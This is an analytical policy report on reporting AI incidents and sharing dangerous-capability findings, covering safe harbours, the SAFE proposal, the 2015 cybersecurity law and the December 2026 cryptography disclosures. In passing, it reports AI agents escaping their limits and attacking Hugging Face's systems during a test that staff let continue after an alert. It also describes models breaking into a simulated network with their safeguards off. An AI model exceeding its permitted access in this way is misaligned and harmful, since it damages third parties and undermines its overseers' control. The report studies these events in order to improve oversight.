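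On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. In the meetings, staff tried to show a video of the whole crash but did not mention the dragging aloud. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that managers had set out to deceive. Cruise later admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal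 investigation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator in June 2024, $1.5 million to NHTSA that September and $500,000 in the criminal case in November. The fines totalled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

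Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The department gave two reasons for the suspension, so it is unclear how much of it was punishment for leaving out facts. But other companies would have seen that hiding details of a crash could put their whole business at risk.

AI developers, by contrast, need no permit to train or sell a model in California. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate there, but that is closer to a registration than a licence. Regulators could also find out what happened in the crash independently, because it occurred on a public street, there was a victim, and they could demand the video. The records of an AI incident often exist only on the developer's servers.

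The Cruise case could also lead developers to expect punishment for any gap in a first report, and so to wait until their account is complete, as OpenAI did for 29 days. All three state laws reduce this risk by letting a developer amend its report as it learns more. A regulator that wants early warnings has to tolerate honest mistakes, such as the error about credentials in OpenAI's first email to Services Australia. Cruise's omission was different, because its staff already knew about the dragging when the company left it out.

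## Confidentiality and legal protection for those who report

No AI breakout has yet clearly met the American states' reporting threshold, so developers could mostly choose whether to disclose the incidents of 2026. A government can encourage disclosure without widening the duty to report, by reducing what a developer loses when it comes forward. At least six different arrangements for doing this are called "protection". They spare a company different losses, but proposals often don't distinguish between them.

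### Six kinds of protection

| Protection | What it spares the reporter | What it costs victims and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: the recipient knows who reported but may not tell outsiders | Bad publicity, lost customers, rivals learning its secrets | Customers cannot avoid a dangerous product, and victims may never hear of the harm |
| De-identification: the recipient removes whatever shows who filed the report or whom it concerns | Exposure if the recipient publishes the lesson or leaks the file | Nobody can ask further questions later, or notice that one company keeps failing |
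| Exemption from public-records requests | Journalists, rivals and lawyers getting the report from the government | The public cannot check what officials did with a warning |
| Bar on using the report as evidence | Having its own account used against it | Victims or regulators must prove the same facts some other way |
| Relief from regulatory penalties | Fines and suspensions | Companies have less reason to take care |
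| Relief from private lawsuits | Damages and legal fees | Victims bear the loss themselves |

Some of these protections do little alone. An agency that promises confidentiality may still have to release a report if a journalist files a public-records request, which is why the three state laws on AI incidents exempt incident reports from such requests. But that exemption covers only the government's copy. Capital One had to give its own investigators' report to the customers who were suing it, and a public-records exemption would not have prevented that.

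The protections also have to come from different authorities. A regulator can waive its own fines, but usually only a legislature can stop victims from suing or keep a report out of court.

In the earlier invented example, an organisation lost 10 by reporting and gained 1, a net loss of 9, compared with an expected loss of 6 if it stayed silent. Suppose that 4 of the 10 is lost reputation and customers, 3 is lawsuits, 1 is fines and 2 is everything else, such as staff time. Waiving the fine would reduce the net loss only to 8, so the organisation would still stay silent. Complete confidentiality would reduce it to 5, and so would waiving the fine and barring lawsuits together.

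Relief from fines and lawsuits also has to be limited to organisations that report. If silent organisations received it too, the expected cost of staying silent would fall from 6 to 5.2, and most of the advantage of reporting would disappear.

Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The survey measured stated intentions, so it does not show how many more reports physicians would actually file. Firms that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which leaves them less to report.

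### What nine industries show

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices that its designers make:

1. The policy goal, which is either to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable for harm.
2. Who submits reports and who receives them.
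3. The type of incident: safety (a system harms people), security (someone attacks the system) or rights (for instance, a violation of civil liberties).
4. How far the danger has developed, from a hazard in the system, through a hazardous situation and a near miss, to actual harm.
5. Whether reporting is voluntary or required by law.
6. Whether reporters are named openly, known only to the recipient, or anonymous.
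7. What the recipient does afterwards: share the information, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action.

A reporting system's policy goal constrains most of its other design choices. A voluntary system meant for learning will receive few reports if they go to an agency that fines the people who send them, as the FAA found in 1975. Wei and Heim conclude that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and that a government wanting both may need two systems.

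In the nine industries, legal duties to report generally cover severe harm, such as deaths in hospitals, airline accidents and malfunctioning medical devices. These duties can produce most of the reports a regulator receives. One analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database came from manufacturers reporting because the law required it. Duties to report may also make companies more careful. In Kesari's study of data breaches, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general.

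Voluntary channels collect the near misses and hazards that fall below a legal threshold. Researchers broadly agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since these did no harm.

Regulators usually receive the compulsory reports, and have the advantage of being able to order repairs. But some have a reason not to ask for reports at all, because a long list of incidents reflects badly on the agency that was supposed to prevent them. Bodies without enforcement powers face less of this pressure, and reporters tend to trust them more.

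A neutral recipient is not enough on its own. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and had NASA run its version, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Railway workers can use the system only if their employer has joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's approval. The 23 companies may well employ a larger share of railway workers than their number suggests, but an AI incident reporting system that relied on developers to enrol could fail in the same way.

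Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary programmes would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run the airlines' employee programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A regulator that works as closely with companies as the FAA does might also come to serve those companies' interests.

The sample is limited to industries with well-established reporting systems. Apart from rail, it provides little evidence of how often such systems fail.

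For AI, the nine cases support a legal duty to report severe incidents to a regulator and a voluntary channel for lesser events, run by a body that cannot punish anyone. The United States has no obvious equivalent of NASA to run the voluntary channel. NIST, one of the three agencies behind October's voluntary incident practices, does not regulate AI developers. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so developers might reasonably see NIST as less independent of that department than pilots consider NASA to be of the FAA.

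Wei and Heim count at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them overlapping, across 22 federal agencies. If every agency with an interest in AI set up its own reporting channel for AI incidents, developers would spend more time on forms and analysts would have to piece together scattered records.

### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, members of an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a voluntary channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hold much of the information about models escaping their limits, are not listed.

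SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected and look for controls that fail repeatedly. Reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers. Where appropriate, SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and advice that other companies can apply. The proposal cites the ASRS as a model.

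According to TinyFish (2026), an AI company, more than 120 organisations back the proposal, which would require companies to preserve nine kinds of evidence after a reportable event. These include the prompts the agent received, a trace of its actions, the software tools it called, its permissions and any human approvals. Such records might have prevented OpenAI's mistake about credentials in the Australian case.

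The table compares SAFE with aviation's terms.

| | ASRS | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports | Anyone in aviation | Organisations that take part |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which has no stake in the outcome | A body created by the industry, with independent governance |
| What they report | Hazards, errors and near misses | AI security incidents and near misses |
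| Deadline | Ten days to qualify for the waiver | "Timely" notice to affected organisations; no number of days in the announcement |
| Identity | NASA returns the identification strip and keeps no copy | De-identification is a principle, not yet a procedure |
| Use as evidence | The FAA may not use the report | No bar |
| Penalties | The FAA waives them for inadvertent violations | No waiver |
| Exclusions | Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts, recent violators | None, since there is no protection to limit |
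| Publication | Public database and newsletter | Some findings, subject to safety considerations |

TinyFish considers the lack of a safe harbour a central weakness, since a company gains little by reporting. The drafters could not have fixed this alone. A private body can promise confidentiality in a contract, but it cannot waive a government's fines, and a court could still order a member to hand over its records. The evidence rules could even leave a company worse off for joining, because it would have to keep the records that a victim's lawyers would ask for, with no assurance about how they could be used.

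According to TinyFish, the alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing threat intelligence. That habit formed around attacks by outsiders, where a company that warns others looks like a responsible victim. But a developer that reports a break-in by its own model is admitting that it caused the harm.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who has filed a report with NASA, objects to who would control SAFE. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he notes that the draft admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to any international public institution. He worries that whoever runs SAFE will decide what counts as an incident. He compares this with the bodies that manage internet addresses, which private organisations set up quickly in the late 1990s but which took almost twenty years to gain wide international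 acceptance.

He also suggests keeping reports confidential but making their lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company concerned could correct errors and point out dangers in publishing, but it would not have the final say, so it could not block publication by presenting embarrassment as a safety risk. The rule suits faults in monitoring or permissions better than findings about weapons, where the lesson itself may be dangerous.

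In late August SAFE was still a draft open for comment.

### The White House proposal of November 2026

Only governments can provide the legal protections that SAFE lacks. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, discussed providing them at a private meeting on 12 November. Two accounts of the meeting differ on whom the protections would cover.

The administration's own statement is narrower. According to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026), task force members discussed ways to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. These companies would mostly be reporting as victims of AI attacks. For AI developers, the statement mentions only progress on national standards for reporting incidents.

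*白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives the fullest account of a broader plan described by an official who asked for anonymity. The official said the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer, so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. Its members argued that the usual standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information.

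This would reverse the stern line the task force took with developers in October. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had also suggested it might sue AI companies over unsafe products. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is on the task force and attended the November meeting.

At least one website presented the plan as settled policy. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force officially announced a 12-month "liability safe harbor" on 14 November. But the meeting took place two days earlier behind closed doors, and the anonymous official described only advice to agencies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) points out that Reuters reported a discussion of possible approaches, with no new rule or legal protection. A developer that reported an incident because of these accounts would have no promise of legal protection.

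Even if every federal agency followed the advice, it would cover only one of the six protections. Victims could still sue, and state attorneys general could still seek fines under state law. In the invented example, removing fines reduced the loss from 10 to 9. Federal agencies can do more damage with export controls than with fines, but neither account says whether the limit would apply to those controls.

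The 12-month period is also a weakness. The US government generally has five years to seek civil fines, so a later administration could act on something a developer reported in 2026. A cautious lawyer would want the agency to promise in writing never to penalise a company for an incident reported during the period. The FAA's waiver also excludes reckless conduct and sets a deadline for reporting, but neither condition appears in the accounts of this policy.

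### The cybersecurity law of 2015

Congress has already given companies more durable protection for one kind of information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address behind an attack or the software flaw it exploited. Companies may share these with each other and with the federal government. The law, which the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2023) chapter sets out, combines several protections:

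- Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving indicators in the way the law prescribes, or for monitoring its own systems for threats.
- The government must keep the indicators it receives out of public-records releases.
- Agencies may not use them to penalise a company's lawful activities, though they may draw on them when writing security rules.
- A company that shares indicators does not give up its trade secrets or legal privileges, or break competition law.

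In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing. Sharing is voluntary, and the law creates no duty to warn anyone.

Congress protected companies from liability for sharing information about an attack, but not for any failures of their own that allowed it. If a bank shares the address of the hackers who robbed it, its customers cannot sue over the sharing, but they can still sue over the bank's weak security. Victims therefore keep most of their rights, but the law offers much less to a company that mainly fears being sued over the incident itself.

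The law would therefore help with only part of an AI incident. Hugging Face could share the technical traces that OpenAI's agents left in its systems, and OpenAI could share details of the software flaw the agents used. But an explanation of why the agents attacked, or why staff let the test continue after an alert, hardly counts as a threat indicator, and other developers would learn most from that explanation.

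The Department of Homeland Security set up an automated system for exchanging indicators under the law. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The legal protections did not change in that period. Companies also share indicators privately, so the figure does not cover all the sharing that the law protects, but it shows that legal protection alone is not enough to keep organisations sharing through a system.

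Companies seem to value the protection. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. CSC 2.0, a group that tracks American cybersecurity policy, says in its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) that weaker liability protections and lapsed contracts strained trust between government and industry that year. Constantin (2026) predicts in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that without the law "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". Neither source gives figures for how much sharing stopped.

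The protection is close to lapsing again. On 2 September 2026 the government extended the law only to 11 December. A company deciding whether to build a reporting system around a legal promise will trust that promise less if Congress renews it for only a few months at a time. Any safe harbour for AI incidents would be more convincing if reports made while the law was in force stayed protected after it lapsed.

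### Does protection reward negligence?

The main objection to protecting developers is that it rewards carelessness and hides harm. One reader of Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of containment failures.

In other industries, secrecy about dangerous products has hurt people. Wei and Heim cite research on manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to hide defects from the public, so customers kept using the products without knowing about the danger.

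Kaplow and Shavell's result resolves part of the objection. Suppose a regulator discovers one in five hidden incidents and fines the company $10 million each time. A careless company that hides its incidents expects to pay an average of $2 million for each. If the regulator fines companies $2 million for each incident they report, carelessness is as expensive as before. If it waives the whole fine, a careless company can avoid any penalty by reporting. Where companies can prevent incidents by taking more care, a reduced fine therefore makes more sense than a waiver.

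Legislators can also exclude the worst conduct from protection, as the FAA does with crimes and deliberate violations. But a rule that excludes "recklessness" invites a dispute over every serious incident, and a company unsure whether it would be protected may not report. A list of excluded acts would be clearer. It could include restarting a test after an alert without recording a reason, deleting logs, or failing to fix a fault that the company had already reported.

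If developers must report an incident within a few days of discovering it to receive protection, they cannot wait to see whether a journalist finds out first. OpenAI notified Australia at least 29 days after it wrote up the incident, which would have missed a deadline like the FAA's ten days. The FAA's five-year limit on repeat use would be harder to copy. A company running millions of agents could use up its one waiver in a week, so withholding protection when the same fault recurs would make more sense.

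A law can also protect an organisation's report of an incident while leaving the underlying facts open to disclosure. Since 2005, US federal law has protected the analysis of an error that a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation, but not the patient's medical record, which the patient's lawyers can still obtain. A similar law for AI would protect a developer's account of what went wrong but leave the original logs available to victims and courts. Engineers could then write frankly about their mistakes without depriving victims of the evidence they need. Because the developer would remain liable for the harm, this protection encourages reporting less than immunity would.

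Confidentiality is less likely to hide harm if it applies to the public but not to those affected. Victims need to know at once because they may have a weakness to repair. The public can wait until the repair is finished or a fixed period has passed. Without the fixed period, a company could postpone publication by never declaring the repair complete.

None of these conditions helps much if nobody would find out that a company had kept an incident quiet. The same reader pointed out that air traffic controllers and radar can reveal a pilot's error even if the pilot doesn't report it, whereas AI developers volunteer nearly all the evidence about their own incidents. Accascina agreed but replied that SAFE would at least create a common record. In the invented example, if the chance of discovery is 2% instead of 20%, the expected loss from silence is only 0.6. Even if the law removed every loss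 from reputation, lawsuits and fines, reporting would still bring a net loss of 1, because the losses from staff time and exposed secrets exceed the benefit of 1 by that amount.

This strengthens the case for another kind of safe harbour, which Bommasani and colleagues recommended in their report for California. It would protect outside researchers who test AI models in good faith, because developers can use their terms of use to close these researchers' accounts or threaten legal action. The protection makes it more likely that someone other than the developer will find a problem first, and it does not excuse the developer for anything its models do.

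## Sharing dangerous-capability findings among companies and governments

A developer that reports an incident risks embarrassment and lawsuits. Reporting a dangerous-capability finding may also help someone carry out an attack, so even a developer with nothing to fear from courts or customers has good reason not to publish everything it has found.

### How a finding differs from an incident

If a model breaks into a company's computers, the company needs a warning and may notice the break-in itself. A test showing only that a model could do this has no victim who needs a warning or might make the matter public. Outsiders are unlikely to hear of the result unless an employee or an evaluator talks, so q in the reporting inequality is close to zero.

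A finding can help attackers even without details. A mathematician who hears that a particular encryption method has a weakness knows where to look and that the search can succeed. If a company reports what its unreleased model can do, its competitors also find out how advanced the model is and may hurry to match it.

Findings also need more checking than incidents. A test shows what a model did in a laboratory, often with its safeguards off, and experts can disagree about whether an attacker could get the same result from the released version. The recipient needs the details that the developer least wants to share to settle that question.

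### Staged disclosure

The usual compromise is staged disclosure, in which a company tells different people different things at different times:

1. The company confirms the finding and limits who can see it internally.
2. It tells whoever can remove the danger, such as the maker of a flawed product. If no single maker is responsible, it may tell a government.
3. The company or the government briefs, in confidence, the organisations that have to put defences in place.
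4. They warn the public that a danger exists and explain what to do about it, without details that would help an attacker.
5. The company publishes the details, either when the defences are ready or on a date it set in advance.

Security researchers have long reported software flaws to the manufacturer before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero team gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw, then normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the repair. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product the flaw was in.

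A team led by Microsoft researchers used similar stages to share a biological finding. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA manufacturers' screening software often missed them. The team worked with the manufacturers to improve the software before publishing, and gave the most sensitive data to a non-profit biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see it. When the paper was published, the improved software still missed a few of the redesigned proteins.

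Each additional organisation that receives a finding can help protect more people but may also leak the details. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of a leak is then about 10% if ten organisations are told, and 63% if 100 are told. It makes sense to start with the few that can protect the most people.

Secrecy also becomes less useful as others get closer to making the same discovery. If a rival's model is likely to find the same weakness in six months, defenders have that long to prepare. After that, keeping the weakness secret mostly leaves potential victims uninformed.

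### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects bank logins, private messages and much else on the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no single manufacturer could repair them.

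The companies told the US government first. They wrote that they had done so "promptly" and had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The United States then told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said his company had also received a briefing, but did not say when.

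On 2 December, NSA officials, together with CISA and the White House cyber office, publicly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). This newer cryptography is meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption.

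Eight companies backed the call for a faster move: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a mathematician interviewed by Paoletto called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. When journalists asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA.

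Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported promptly or how long the government waited before warning the public.

Withholding so much also caused problems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a "messy and confusing" process in which the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. In *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official said that people did not need to hoard food. Part of the confusion came from timing. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum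 standards. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, many people could not tell whether it concerned the same research. It did not, but the companies did not say so until 5 December.

The secrecy was also incomplete. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods. It did not describe any of them as broken, but outsiders used the list to guess which ones the discovery affected. An agency can hardly avoid giving such clues when it tells people how to protect themselves.

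Organisations that had to act received conflicting signals about how fast to move. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their migration to the first half of 2027. A US presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. The NCSC kept its target of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. To judge which pace suited it, a hospital or a bank needed to know whether its systems used the weakened algorithms.

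This delay can do harm even if nobody can break the encryption yet. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Switching to stronger encryption protects new messages but not those already copied.

### Findings that companies and governments published

Anthropic has been much more open about other cryptographic findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) described two improved attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. Before publishing its 30 November research, Anthropic showed it to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, who could then assess it publicly. They found it interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use.

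On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had designed the network in consultation with the NCSC and had not deliberately included a way in.

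*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show how the public versions behave. AISI also disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Readers can therefore judge how alarming the result is, which nobody can do with the cryptographic weaknesses.

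| Finding in 2026 | Danger to systems in use | Told before the public | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks of July | None | – | Both attacks, in detail |
| Anthropic's theoretical attack of 30 November | None in practice | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The research papers |
| Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in current cryptography | Real but not immediate, according to the US and UK agencies | The US government, the NCSC and some companies | That the weaknesses exist, and which newer standards avoid them |
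| AISI's cyber tests | Indirect, since the network was a simulation | – | The models' names, results and test conditions |

(A dash marks information missing from the published accounts.)

AISI could be open because the routes the models found do not lead into anyone's real computers. Criminals can learn from the report which models are worth misusing, but OpenAI controls access to those models and can strengthen their safeguards. Nobody has similar control over a mathematical weakness, which anyone with enough skill can exploit once they know about it.

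### When the government may want to use the weakness

A government that learns of a weakness first may prefer to exploit it rather than have it fixed, as the NSA did for years with a flaw in Windows. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the cryptographic weaknesses. He has no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could answer. He argues that if the agency did know, earlier disclosure could have avoided a rushed and expensive migration.

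He thinks the government's process for reviewing software flaws tends towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access to information if they spoke. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms. Most of the useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

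Some facts count against the suspicion. An agency that wanted to exploit a weakness for as long as possible would be unlikely to tell the world to abandon today's cryptography sooner. At least two companies and another government also know about the weakness, and any of them could object if the NSA misled the public about the danger. The two companies made their discoveries within months of each other, so the NSA has reason to expect a hostile government to make the discovery too.

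But the NSA can still benefit from the details being withheld. Foreign governments and businesses that do not know which algorithms are weak will replace some of them late, and the agency may be able to read their messages until then. The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so officials with an interest in exploiting the weakness may have influenced how long it stays secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether a delay protects users or an intelligence operation.

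The objection is therefore a poor reason to keep the government uninformed, since only a government could have warned its classified networks and its allies through secure channels, but it is a better reason not to let one agency decide the next steps alone. A developer could report to the NSA and a defensive agency such as CISA at the same time, and could announce a publication date before officials can argue for delay. The US government generally cannot classify a private company's independent research, except on nuclear weapons. Still, after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, a developer might hesitate to publish against the government's wishes.

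### Channels among developers

Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum's members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks

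A company that receives such information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or improving safeguards. This only partly addresses the fear of helping a rival, because engineers who are forbidden to copy a competitor's method still know that the competitor's model succeeded.

The Forum reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. This is weak evidence, because the Forum is assessing its own programme and its brief gives no examples. Two of its members made the cryptographic discoveries, and neither has said whether it used the agreement to tell the other. Developers outside the Forum, including xAI and the Chinese companies, would not receive a warning through it. The Forum plans to admit more developers and explore sharing with governments.

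Competition law limits what developers can do together. Rivals may usually exchange technical information about a danger, and in 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. The legal risk grows if the exchange includes information about prices, customers or launch dates. If two developers discover that their next models could help a novice make a weapon, they can probably compare test results lawfully. But if they also agree to postpone both launches, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even though the delay would make the public safer.

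The antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity law would be unlikely to cover a finding that a model can discover new mathematics. In December 2024, US authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which left companies with less official guidance. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty with a narrow exemption for sharing safety findings. It would need to exclude agreements on prices and customers, because companies could otherwise use a safety forum as cover for a cartel.

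### Channels with government institutes

Developers share findings with governments mainly through voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these with the American institute in August 2024, giving it access to major models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results late that year. In 2026 the British institute, AISI, published its results for the Astra models on its own, months after officials had told its American counterpart to stop publishing reviews.

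Under the agreements, the developer decides what to submit. It has no legal duty under them to report findings it makes itself, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings on cryptography. US public-records law generally exempts confidential commercial information, so a developer can share trade secrets without making them available to journalists. The institute still has to decide which other developers to warn, and it may need the first developer's consent to warn them.

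The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues wanted governments to give AI developers classified intelligence about threats. They ranked information and incident sharing second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because trusted channels are expensive to build.

A wider network of institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Its published work consists mainly of joint exercises to compare testing methods. One early exercise used a Meta model that anyone could download, so no developer had to share confidential information with the members. The cryptography warning could reach Britain without this network because the two countries' intelligence agencies already had classified channels. Kenya's institute has no comparable connection, and a country in Kenya's position may have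 learned of the weaknesses from the news.

### International bodies that can keep secrets

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) argues that an international body can obtain more information if it can keep secrets. A government with evidence that another country is breaking a treaty may fear that revealing it would expose a spy or a satellite's abilities, and a company with evidence of unfair trade may fear that rivals would see its costs. Both are more likely to share their evidence with a body that will examine it and act on it without publishing it.

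Carnegie and Carson's best-known evidence concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the agency. The IAEA then became more willing to use intelligence from member states and better at protecting it. In February 1993, for example, it showed its board American satellite images of a North Korean nuclear site in a closed session. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) found that governments shared more intelligence with the agency after it improved its protections, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Carnegie and Carson also find support for their argument in trade disputes, war crimes trials and foreign investment.

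The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme and the end of the Cold War came at about the same time as the IAEA's reforms, and either could have made governments more willing to share. The argument also seems to conflict with Ge's finding that isolated countries reported more outbreaks after WHO gained the power to publish without their consent. This may be because WHO can often learn of an outbreak from journalists or doctors, which makes its threat to publish credible. The IAEA needed satellite images that only a few governments had, so it could not pressure them by threatening to publish the images itself. AI developers hold nearly all the evidence about their unreleased models, so capability findings are more like the satellite images than the outbreaks.

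Even so, most of the governments that Carnegie and Carson studied were informing on others, whereas a developer would be reporting on itself. Confidentiality gives it little reason to do that. A confidential international body might therefore receive more tips about rivals' models than reports from developers about their own. Those tips could still be valuable, since developers understand each other's systems better than most governments do.

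Secrecy also weakens accountability, because people cannot easily challenge evidence they have not seen. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it could not give Iran some of the documents behind allegations of weapons research, because the countries that had shown them to the agency had not handed them over. Secrecy also gives more influence to governments with large intelligence services, which can choose what to share and whom to accuse. The agency can correct for this only if it has its own experts. Early in 2003 the United States gave it papers suggesting that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and the agency's staff quickly found that the documents were forged.

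A body that handled AI findings would need similar expertise, and a way for someone to check its work without publishing the findings. It could report how many warnings it received, how quickly it passed them on and how many led to a repair. An independent reviewer with access to the files could check whether the body had kept anything secret merely to spare a company or government embarrassment.

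### Schemes for exchange across borders

No such body exists for AI, and current international schemes are more modest. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of serious AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*. Countries would first agree on categories and what details to record, then test secure ways of exchanging reports.

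Wong wants governments and businesses that use AI to report, because most information about frontier models now comes from their developers. A bank that sees a model misbehave has no model sales to protect, so its reports could be used to check the developer's account. But users can report only what they notice, and they would rarely learn about a model's abilities before it goes on sale. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong spoke, said that expert talks would follow. They set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

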